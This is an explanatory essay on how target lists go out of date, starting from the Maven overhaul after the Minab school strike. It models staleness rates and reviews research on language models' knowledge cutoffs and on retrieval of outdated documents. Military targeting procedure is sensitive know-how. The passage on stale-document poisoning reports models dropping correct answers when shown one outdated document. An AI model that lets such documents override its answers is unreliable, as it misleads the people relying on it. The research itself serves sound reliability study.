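After the school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's September reporting by the news site The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also brought more open-source information into the process and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

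The first change is ambiguous. Erfan quotes a description of the new function, which can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". If the software rereads only the reports that already support a record, it would be a faster version of the circular check. It may notice that the reports are old or contradict each other, but it can't discover a school that none of them mentions.

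Open-source information makes automated checks for old data much more valuable because it comes from outside the military's databases. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Such checks are also the best argument for using more AI, since software can search local websites for thousands of buildings overnight, which no team of analysts could do, and show people where the websites conflict with the databases.

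Public listings can also be wrong. A map service may keep showing a school that closed years ago, and an enemy could register an ammunition depot as a kindergarten. A mismatch between a listing and military data should therefore prompt someone to check the site again, but it can't settle the question alone. These checks require staff, and Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. The reports of the overhaul don't mention any plan to rebuild the team.

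Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets and can't on its own correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. If Maven flags the hypothetical compound and an analyst confirms that it is a clinic, the site comes off this week's strike list. But MIDB still lists it as a depot until someone files a change request, so the next planner may find the old entry.

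Letting the software change the database itself is risky because a mistaken correction could remove a real missile site, or take a hospital off the no-strike list, and the error would then spread to every system that reads the database. A safer form of write-back would have Maven draft the change request, attach the evidence and track the request until the responsible office answered. It is unclear from the summaries of Bloomberg's report whether any of the changes do this.

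The military may also have held back some of what it learned. Cohen reports that Central Command "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the Minab strike, although his sources thought the material could help commanders who were still ordering strikes. An American official said that the formal investigation was meant to replace the delayed intelligence review and that the two could not run at the same time.

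Nobody has published a test of the new functions. A simple test would mix old records of sites known to have changed with records that are still correct, and count how many of each Maven flags. The public accounts also don't specify how often staff must now refresh a planned target. The right interval depends on how quickly places on the list change.

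## How fast a target list goes out of date

Suppose that 1% of the sites on a target list change use every year, for example because the army closes a depot or turns a barracks over to a housing agency. No military appears to have published a real figure, so the 1% is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It is enough to estimate how many records would be stale and how much reviewing would keep that number down.

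### From a rate of change to a number of stale records

If 1% of sites change each year, the chance that a site stays the same for seven years is 0.99⁷, or about 93.2%. Seven years is the reported age of the imagery behind the Minab target. A record based on evidence that old would have about a 6.8% chance of being out of date, so about 68 records on a list of 1,000 would be out of date.

Sites can change on any day of the year, so mathematicians use a smooth version of the same sum. Let λ (lambda) be the rate of change per year and t the age of the evidence in years. The chance that the record is wrong is

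1 − e^(−λt)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. With λ = 0.01 and t = 7, the answer is again 6.8%. For a quick estimate one can just multiply the rate by the age, which gives 7%. That is slightly too high, because it counts a site twice if it changed twice.

The records on a real list are not all the same age. If staff get new evidence for each site every T years, in rotation, some records will rest on evidence from yesterday and others on evidence almost T years old. Averaging the first formula over all these ages gives the share of the list that is stale at a typical moment:

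1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With a seven-year cycle, about 3.4% of records are stale. This is roughly half the earlier figure because the average record is half as old.

*Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, calculates how often a search engine must revisit web pages to keep its copies up to date. If it visits a page as often as the page changes on average, its copy is correct only 63% of the time, because some changes come just after a visit and the copy stays wrong until the next one. To have 80% of its copies correct, the search engine must visit pages about twice as often as they change.

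The first formula also gives the maximum age of the evidence for a chosen level of risk. If 1% of sites change each year, keeping the risk for each record at or below 0.1% requires evidence no more than about 37 days old. A list of 1,000 sites would then need about 27 new observations a day.

All these results depend heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed share of sites changing each year | Stale records in 1,000 if all evidence is seven years old | Average number stale with a seven-year refresh cycle | Oldest evidence that keeps the risk to 0.1% |
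|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 1 year |
| 1% | 68 | 34 | 37 days |
| 5% | 295 | 156 | 7 days |

Not every stale record would endanger civilians. If an ammunition depot becomes a tank workshop, its record is wrong but the site is still military. The rate at which military sites turn into schools, clinics or homes must be lower than the overall rate of change.

### Which date starts the clock

In these formulas, t has to run from the observation date. Engineers call t the age of information, which is the time since the newest update the user has received was generated. The measure comes from *Real-time status* (Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, 2012), and early work on it dealt with safety messages between cars. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that a delayed update does not reset the age to zero. If a message takes three seconds to arrive, its information is already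 three seconds old.

A review that reuses the old image adds no newer information, so the evidence keeps aging. In 2026 the invented compound's 2014 photograph is 12 years old, and at the assumed rate there is an 11% chance that the site has changed. Counting from the 2022 review instead would give an age of four years and a 4% chance, about a third of the real risk.

A target record may still be out of date after a reviewer checks it against a new image. Suppose reviewers miss half of all changes when they look at new images, and one of them sees no change at a site whose previous evidence was seven years old. The chance that the record is out of date falls from 6.8% to 3.5%, about what it would be if the evidence were three and a half years old. Entering today's date in the database would therefore make the record seem more current than it is.

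In *The Age of Incorrect Information*, Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019) criticize the age of information for rising even while the information is still right. They propose the age of incorrect information, which stays at zero while the record is right and, once it is wrong, measures the time since it was last right. In 2016 the compound's evidence was two years old, but its age of incorrect information was zero because the army was still there. By 2026 that age was about nine years, because the army had left in 2017.

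Maatouk and colleagues give the example of a machine that is overheating while its operator believes the temperature is normal. The damage gets worse the longer the mistake lasts. But for a single strike, it matters only whether the record is wrong, not how long it has been wrong, because a missile does the same harm to a clinic that opened last week as to one that opened eight years ago.

How long an entry has been wrong matters more before a war starts, because each extra year is another year in which one could start. Auditors could also usefully measure this time, because it shows how long an organisation takes to notice its mistakes. But nobody can calculate it without knowing when the site changed, so it usually becomes known only after someone has found the error. A decision aid can show an officer the age of the information before then.

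### Three checks can be worth only one

Suppose three agencies check each record, and each misses 30% of the stale ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three would miss about 2.7% of the stale records (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about two of the 68.

Now suppose all three agencies consult the same database. They all miss the same errors, so the chance that an error gets through is still 30%, and about 20 stale records survive all three checks. A fourth agency using the same database would not help, but one check against a separate source, also with a 30% miss rate, would cut the number to about six. This is why comparing several databases achieved so little before the Belgrade bombing.

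Separate sources are not always enough, because they can all miss the same changes. Some changes, such as a clinic moving into a warehouse without altering it, can't be seen from above. If 30% of changes were like this, three agencies using three different satellites would all miss the same 30%. Only another kind of evidence could reveal those changes.

### More targets in the same number of hours

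If reviewers have 500 hours in total, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets but only six minutes on each of 5,000. Software that proposes targets faster therefore leaves less time to check each one, unless the military adds reviewers or the software also speeds up the checking.

The loss could be worse than proportional. Suppose it takes half an hour to find and read a new source about a site. In six minutes, a reviewer can only reread the existing record, which cannot show that the site has changed. If all 5,000 records have seven-year-old evidence, about 338 are stale, and rereading leaves all of them on the list. If the reviewers instead checked 1,000 records for half an hour each and ignored the rest, then with a 30% miss rate they would find about 47 stale records and leave 291. If commanders struck only sites that the reviewers had checked, about 20 of the 1,000 would still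 have stale records.

Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help. Kaul and colleagues showed that the update rate that keeps users best informed differs from the rate that makes fullest use of the system. A source that sends updates as fast as it can creates a backlog, so each update is old by the time it arrives. The same would happen if analysts received images faster than they could examine them and worked through them in order of arrival. They would do better to start with the newest image of each site.

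Reviewers also have to decide how often to check each site. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that a search engine keeps more of its copies of web pages correct by visiting every page equally often than by visiting pages in proportion to how often they change. In one of their examples, five pages change between one and five times a day and the search engine can make five visits a day. The best schedule never visits the fastest-changing page, because its copy goes out of date so soon after each visit that visiting the other pages keeps more copies correct.

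A search engine can tolerate an out-of-date copy of one page, but a military that stopped tracking a class of targets would have to remove them from the list or look again immediately before each strike. Most buildings probably change much more slowly than this, though. At low rates of change, the same formula gives a number of reviews that rises with the square root of the rate, so a type of site that changes four times as fast should get twice as many reviews.

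### Targets that move

For a missile launcher or a mobile air-defence battery, λ makes more sense per hour than per year. If we assume that a battery moves every 12 hours on average, the chance that it is still where it was sighted is about 98% after 18 minutes, 78% after three hours and 2% after 48 hours.

Russia's first strikes on Ukraine in 2022 often relied on out-of-date target positions. *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (Bronk, Reynolds and Watling, 2022) describes how an agent's report on a Ukrainian air-defence position went to a command system in Moscow, then into a military district's plan for the next 24 hours, and then to a unit with missiles. This took at least 48 hours. The missiles usually landed within 3 to 10 metres of their aiming points, but the Ukrainian batteries had often left by then.

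*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Russia attacked about 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites in the first 48 hours, but only about 10% of the mobile ones. It also describes Russian target lists that did not respond to new information. When somebody spotted a moving target again, staff apparently added the new location without deleting the old one. RUSI, the London defence institute that published the study, calls it testimony rather than academic research, because much of the Ukrainian military data behind it is still secret.

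Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that the delay between detection and artillery fire varied. Some Ukrainian soldiers recalled a gap of almost three hours, but another battery came under fire while it was still getting its bearings. They add that Russian forces have since become much more experienced at finding small, mobile targets.

Shortening the time from sighting to strike solves much of the problem with mobile targets. It helps very little when the target is a fixed site and the evidence is seven years old, because striking two days sooner barely changes the age of the evidence. Russia had this problem in Ukraine, where, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, many of the places it struck had not been military positions for years.

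A strike on a vacated position may waste only a missile in an empty field, but in a town it can kill civilians. Euromaidan Press' *Precision missiles hit the coordinates. Investigators ask who was still standing there* (2026) describes an investigation by the documentation groups Truth Hounds and Project Expedite Justice into four Russian strikes of this general kind. The groups concluded that one of them, on a café in Kramatorsk in 2023, was a war crime.

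### How far to trust these numbers

The formulas assume that sites change at random and independently of each other. But armies often move because they expect an attack. Ukraine started dispersing its ammunition a week before the invasion, sped this up in the last three days, and moved aircraft and air defences only hours beforehand. A peacetime average rate of change would not reflect this. At the assumed rate, a list of 1,000 sites with no evidence older than 37 days should contain at most about one stale record. If 50 sites emptied in the week before a war, after the latest pictures were taken, the list would contain about 50.

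A single rate for the whole list is also unrealistic. If 900 of the sites are large bases that change at 0.2% a year and the other 100 are rented offices that change at 8.2%, the average is still 1%. After seven years about 56 records would be stale, fewer than the 68 from the simple formula, but 44 of them would be for offices. An officer who applied the average rate to an office would estimate a 7% risk that its record was stale, when the actual risk was 44%.

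The rate of change is the largest uncertainty. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their assumption of random change by fetching about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. The assumption fit well where there was enough data, but four months was too short to measure pages that rarely changed. The rate for buildings is even harder to measure. If 1% of sites change each year, a team that watches 100 sites for a year would expect to see one change.

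The Minab strike doesn't supply a rate either, because nobody has published how many of the other records on the list were stale.

A military could estimate the rate from its own list without waiting years. Staff could pick 300 records at random, get new evidence about what each site is used for, and count the records that are wrong. If the old evidence was seven years old and 20 records were stale, the rate would be about 1% a year, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The new evidence would have to be good enough to reveal a change of use, because every missed change would make the list look more current than it was.

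## Experiments on what models know after their training ends

A language model goes out of date much as a target list does, but nobody can look up how old the information behind a particular answer is. The model's effective cutoff varies by subject and may fall years before the stated knowledge cutoff or a few months after it.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Much of the text that developers collect before the cutoff comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A copy made in 2023 includes pages that have not changed since 2016. Other websites republish Wikipedia articles without updating them, so the archive can hold several versions of the same article. Older versions outnumber recent ones, which have had less time to spread.

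In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure a model's effective cutoff without seeing its training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, word by word. The score, called perplexity, is low when a text resembles what the model learned. After discarding the most extreme scores, they averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

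Models trained on a collection called the Pile best fitted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, which matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. But the RedPajama model best fitted versions from mid-2019, although its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Filters meant to remove duplicates had missed many of these older versions because the copies differed slightly, for example in their citation numbers.

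Perplexity shows which version of a text a model fits best, but not whether the model answers questions correctly. To test that, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the scores. The questions must be about something new, or a model could answer them from old knowledge. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), an earlier benchmark built from daily news, therefore requires each article to report an event that is new on its publication date.

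Two studies from late 2026 test models on financial facts, which have exact dates. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers American inflation, share prices and interest rates. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions about the Chinese and American economies and markets for each month up to September 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Subject | Measured end of knowledge | Source |
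|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | April 2026 | Finance | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | February 2026 | Finance | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Finance | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | News | December 2024, after a first drop in February 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | News | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
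| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | News | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | US economic figures | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |

The three studies define the end of a model's knowledge differently, so gaps of a month or two between their results mean little. But Llama 3.3's knowledge of economic figures ended more than two years before its knowledge of the news, which is probably too large a gap for the different definitions to explain.

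The date a model's knowledge ends can also vary by subject within one study. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge ended in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industries and in August for economic policy. Its overall accuracy had started to decline in October 2025, eight months before the stated cutoff. A model's knowledge of the months just before its stated cutoff can therefore be poor.

### How far accuracy falls

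In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One model's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. On new articles from those two years, the older model's perplexity was up to 16% worse, and the gap widened as time passed. It did worst on names and numbers, and its knowledge of politics went out of date faster than its knowledge of lifestyle topics. A model 60% larger went out of date just as fast.

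They also asked models who held various government posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially the further back a model's training had ended.

For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 without web search in April 2023. It never got more than 15% right on questions about fast-changing facts or about events since 2022.

Newer models know more, so their accuracy can fall further on questions about events after their training. Li and colleagues asked models for the quarterly earnings of 50 large American companies without giving them any documents. GPT-5.6-Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% for results published after its knowledge ended. Some of this drop came from the later questions being harder, since a much older model used as a control also did about nine points worse on them. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40%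 to 30%, but nearly all of that drop disappeared after correcting for the harder questions.

GPT-5.6-Sol could have scored 31% without knowing nearly a third of the later results, because an answer within 10% counted as correct and a good guess from earlier quarters will often be that close. Qian and colleagues had a similar problem. Repeating the previous month's value gave the right answer to 47% of their numerical questions, so they left those questions out when they measured knowledge. A test on military sites would need the same precaution, because most depots are still in use as depots a year later and a model with old information would score well on them.

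Models can also fail to use newer information they have. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. The researchers then trained it a little further on the 2022 answers to questions it could already sometimes get right. Its score for 2022 on other questions rose by up to 62%. The extra training didn't contain the answers to those questions, so the model must already have had many of them.

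### Does a model know that time has passed?

Developers can put today's date in a model's instructions, and the model will usually repeat it when asked. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the date affects anything beyond that answer. They gave models openings such as "In 2024 there" and checked whether the most likely next word was in the past tense, like "was", or in the present or future, like "will". The model's implicit current year is the year at which the past tense is no longer the most likely.

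Giving a model a new date changed the year it stated in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by its choice of verb in only 1.7%. The researchers used fairly small open models, and choosing a verb is very different from judging whether a report is too old. Still, a correct answer to "what year is it?" is poor evidence that a model will treat its own knowledge as old.

Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine or a database, have to decide when to look something up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. In each one, an agent had already looked something up and the user returned to the subject after a short or long gap. The subject could be a stock price or a published regulation. Human volunteers or paid annotators judged whether the agent should check again.

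The researchers tested 18 models. Guessing would earn a score of 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not the information was likely to have changed. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

A short reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a good deal, and extra training greatly improved several small models, so developers can probably fix much of the problem. Those models are now old, but *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, cites the result as evidence that access to the time is not enough.

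Newer agents still make timing mistakes. *Words to World* (2026) tests agents in simulated physical environments, and 15 of its tasks had timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on ten of these tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models each did so on eight. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the models, and they test scheduling an action, which is a different skill from doubting an old report.

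### Does the answer come with a warning?

Models often decline to answer when a question is plainly about something they never learned. Pęzik and colleagues told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. When asked about events after each model's last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time and Grok-4 77%, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the time and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%.

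Qian and colleagues had models choose an answer to each question and mark it as known or guessed. For facts from after each model's knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 marked every answer as a guess, while Llama 3.3 marked 22% as known, although its accuracy was no better than chance.

GPT-5's warnings were less useful for earlier facts. It claimed to know only 38% of all the facts, but it was correct on 61% of the facts it claimed not to know.

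A fact that has changed is harder to catch than an event missing from the model's training data. If someone asks who runs an organisation, the model can name the previous head, an answer that was once correct. Pęzik and colleagues describe a Llama model that advised on lead levels in workers' blood using older American limits, without mentioning the stricter European rules that appeared in 2024.

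*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' uncertainty could separate facts that had changed since training from facts that had not. The researchers asked six small models 3,511 questions about who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies. The usual measures of confidence averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model named someone who had left the post before the model's training ended, its certainty was higher than for a typical correct answer in 31% of cases.

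The models' internal numbers could help identify outdated answers. A simple program trained to read them scored between 0.80 and 0.93. If a checker could look up only a fifth of the answers, this program would pick out 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a check based on the model's uncertainty.

A third method found 49% without looking inside the model. It used the formula for ageing target records, 1 − e^(−λt), with λ based on how often each fact had changed in the past. A military that buys a closed commercial model could use this method if it knows how often such facts change. The program that reads the model's internal numbers was also less accurate for facts that seldom appeared with dates in public text, which would probably include most facts about minor military units.

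### Why retraining and editing don't solve the problem

Retraining moves the cutoff forward, but the new training data still include old pages, and the model's knowledge starts going out of date before anyone can use it. GPT-6-Astra came out in September 2026 with a stated cutoff in April. The delay between cutoff and use can be much longer on classified networks. Retraining a large model is also expensive, so developers can't do it every time control of a town changes.

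Continuing to train an existing model takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. Lazaridou and colleagues kept adjusting their model as new articles arrived. Its perplexity improved by about 40% on words that had recently become common, but by only about 1% across all words. Its predictions of new text still got worse over time, though more slowly, and it also became worse at predicting older text. Researchers call this second problem catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the adjustments that store new information overwrite some of the old.

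Developers can also edit a single fact by changing selected numbers inside the model. As Elbadry and colleagues point out, somebody must first identify the fact that needs changing. A stale target record presents the same difficulty. The database is simple to correct, but somebody must first learn that, for example, a depot has become a clinic.

An edit may also fail to change related knowledge. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited models to shift their implicit current year, their stated year hardly changed. An edit about who controls a town might similarly leave a model's assumptions about the troops stationed there unchanged, although the experiment didn't test such facts.

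Retrieval avoids changing the model, but the model may still favour its old knowledge over a document that contradicts it.

### What this could mean for targeting

Training data seldom records what a particular building is used for, so a model usually has little to remember about it, right or wrong. The greater danger is outdated background beliefs about who controls a town, what a unit or organisation does, or which place a name refers to, because a model relies on these when it reads new evidence. This is an inference from tests on civilian facts, of which the closest to military targeting are questions about who leads or owns an organisation.

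Suppose the government in the port town with the invented compound disbands its coastal brigade in 2025 and turns the members into an unarmed harbour rescue service. Local people keep using the old name. A report from yesterday describes "forty people from the coastal brigade" moving into the customs house. A model whose knowledge of the town ends in 2024 could summarise this as enemy troops occupying a building. The report is accurate and one day old, so checking its observation date would not reveal the mistake.

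The risk should be much smaller if the report explains what the brigade has become. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and questions that the articles answered. One model's training had stopped at the end of 2008 and the other's at the end of 2009, but they scored the same. However, intelligence reports are often written for specialists who already know what the coastal brigade is, so the model has to rely on its training for that information.

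## Experiments on retrieval of outdated documents

If yesterday's report doesn't mention that a coastal brigade is now a rescue service, another document might. Retrieval helps only if the search finds that document and the model relies on it over older documents that contradict it. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly on public facts such as who coaches a football team, but apparently nobody has published such a test on target records.

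### From document to answer

Retrieval software first collects intelligence reports, database entries and analysts' notes in one store. A report can already be years old when the software adds it.

The software then splits the documents into passages, which it adds to an index. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If a document changes after the index was last updated, the index still holds the old text. Some systems also save search results and reuse them for similar questions. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out that a saved result can match a question perfectly and still be out of date because the page it came from has changed.

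When someone asks a question, the search returns the passages closest to it, measured by shared words or similar embeddings. Neither measure takes dates into account. A question about a naval facility will match an old report on it better than a note that the site is now a school. Old reports also tend to outnumber the correction, because a base that operated for 20 years leaves paperwork from that whole period and its closure may produce only one memo.

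A second program, called a re-ranker, often compares each passage with the question and sorts the passages by relevance. The software passes the first few to the language model, which writes the answer. Those passages may all be old, or they may include old and new ones that contradict each other.

### How often the old version comes up

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024. Where a fact had changed, they had a language model write a question with a current and an outdated answer. They produced 96,124 questions and kept both versions of each article in the search index.

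An ordinary keyword search put the outdated version among the first five results for 88% of questions and the current version for 87%. When the researchers lowered the scores of older documents, the outdated version appeared for only 50% of questions. But the current version also appeared less often, for 70%, presumably because newer pages on other subjects ranked above it.

Re-rankers have similar trouble. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 19 of them on 7,316 questions, each with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones. Every passage carried its date. When a wrong passage ranked above the correct one, it was outdated rather than merely unhelpful in 84% to 98% of cases. That range partly depends on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with, but the rankings were also poor. A re-ranker based on GPT-4o put the correct passage in the top five for 99% of questions that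 explicitly asked for the latest fact, but its average score was about what it would have earned by ranking that passage second every time. A system that passed on the top five results would nearly always include the correct passage, usually with an outdated one above it.

### What one outdated passage does

Ouyang and colleagues next tested whether models could pick out the current information themselves. They gave each model three dated passages, told it the current date and instructed it to prefer the most current information. One passage always contained the current answer. The other two were either both unhelpful, or one unhelpful and one outdated. The models could also answer "I don't know", so the figures don't add up to 100%.

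| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found a larger effect in a smaller experiment. They gave Qwen2.5-7B four numbered statements and told it that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With one relevant statement and three unrelated ones, it answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced an unrelated statement with an older version of the relevant fact, it answered only 33 correctly, and the larger Qwen3-14B answered 65. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the researchers retrieved about 34 statements instead of four, even though the newest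 fact was always among them.

These models are small, but GPT-5.5, a much stronger one, also failed in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026). Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which official medical advice, law, software documentation or platform rules had reversed. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then showed the model one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

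In a medical test of two open models, an outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. Instructing the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. A military developer has good reason to give that instruction, because a model's memory of individual buildings is poor, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat an outdated record.

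Earlier experiments help explain why models accept stale records. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed the answers in documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, then asked six models 1,294 questions. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. The models rejected wildly wrong values more often than slightly wrong ones, but this offers little protection against stale records, which are usually plausible because they were once true.

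### What dates can fix

Ahmed and colleagues used 50 of their reversals to test whether putting dates on documents helps models recognize outdated advice. They showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the models were supposedly answering. The document's advice was valid on the first date but not on the second, yet the models' answers changed little. When the researchers also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

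This works well for law, where courts and legislatures announce changes. A depot can become a clinic without any announcement, so an expiry date would be more practical for target records. An analyst can write "do not rely on this after March 2017 without new evidence" without knowing what will happen to the building. The experiment didn't test expiry dates of this kind.

Another remedy is recency weighting, which raises the scores of newer documents. An and colleagues tested one such method, TempRALM, using a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 100. On questions about changing facts it scored 78, compared with 62 for an ordinary re-ranker. On facts that don't change, the score fell from 61 to 40. The researchers had given those passages random dates, so the drop shows the effect of recency weighting when dates are meaningless. They got a better result by automatically rewriting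 the re-ranker's instructions, with one version scoring 78 on changing facts and 61 on stable ones.

Ahmed and colleagues' recency-aware re-ranker reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate. It helped little without dates, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated document. Military records are vulnerable to this because a date, such as the invented compound's 2022 date, can mark an edit rather than new evidence.

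Models can favour passages with newer dates even when nobody asks them to. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages. They then added invented dates, giving the newest to the lowest-ranked passage, and had the models rank the passages again. All seven moved newer-looking passages up. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, out of a possible 90, so the typical effect was modest, but one passage moved 95 places. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

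Sorting passages by date isn't reliable either. When Ouyang and colleagues put the newest of the three passages first instead of the most relevant one, Llama 3.1 70B's share of correct answers rose from 81% to 88%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's share fell from 54% to 41%. Qwen did best with the newest passage last. A developer would have to retest the order whenever the model changed.

### Linking old versions to new ones

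Software can also record that one document replaces another. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stored 100 facts and then revised 50 of them. Without links between versions, Qwen3-8B gave the current answer to 33% of questions about revised facts and the old answer to 53%. With perfect links, it gave the current answer to 86%. When the model had to identify the replacements itself, it gave the current answer to 79% and the old answer to 9%.

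With Llama-3.1-8B, the same method eliminated old answers but also reduced current answers from 70% to 59%. Other versions of the system avoided that drop and reached about 95%, so the problem seems to be the design rather than the links themselves.

Documents with different titles and wording are harder to link. *GVD* (2026) presents a program that grouped 120 company documents into families of versions and looked for contradictions between them. The program scored 0.97 for the grouping, where 1 means no missed or false links. It sent important contradictions to a person to settle. The documents were guidelines and policies, which an organisation revises deliberately, whereas a field report seldom mentions which earlier report it contradicts.

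People sometimes need old versions of documents, although deleting them all would be simpler. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which a search limited to current legal texts returned the wrong version of a provision. After a strike, investigators need to see the record as it was on the day of the strike, even if someone has since corrected it.

### Ten documents about one building

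Suppose an officer in 2026 asks a decision aid, "What is the naval facility on Pier Road used for?" The aid's document store contains nine reports from 2016 that call the site a naval facility and one 2021 note from an analyst that calls it a school. The software passes the five highest-scoring documents to a language model.

In a hypothetical example, nine reports have similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.90, and a note scores 0.70 because it doesn't contain the word "naval". Plain similarity search ranks the note tenth. The model receives five reports that agree with each other and identifies the site as a naval facility.

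A recency weighting gives each document a freshness score that halves after a fixed period, called the half-life. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a system that adds the two scores together:

0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × freshness

Its default half-life of 14 days may suit news, but here it would give all ten documents a freshness of nearly zero and leave their order unchanged. A half-life of five years makes more sense for a building. It gives the ten-year-old reports a freshness of 0.25 and the five-year-old note 0.5.

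The software could also multiply similarity by freshness, which *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) recommends when freshness matters a lot. With these numbers, the choice decides whether the model ever sees the note:

| Scoring method | Best naval report | Weakest naval report | School note | Note's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.700 | 10th |
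| Similarity plus freshness | 0.705 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 10th |
| Similarity times freshness | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.350 | 1st |

Multiplication works here only if the software applies it to all ten documents. Many systems save time by reweighting only the best matches from the first search. If this one reweighted only the top five, the note would never get a freshness score.

The weighting also depends on dates that reflect the age of the information. If somebody corrected a typo in the best naval report in 2022 and the software used that date, the report's score would rise to 0.52 and exceed the note's. If the analyst had mistaken a barracks sports ground for a playground, the weighting would still rank the mistaken note first.

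Ranking the note first doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the other four documents describe the site as a naval facility. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models generally give the answer that most of the passages support. GPT-4 mostly kept its original answer when one of three passages contradicted it, but only about half the time when two did. Nine reports could also be weaker evidence than they appear, since they might all be based on the same photograph.

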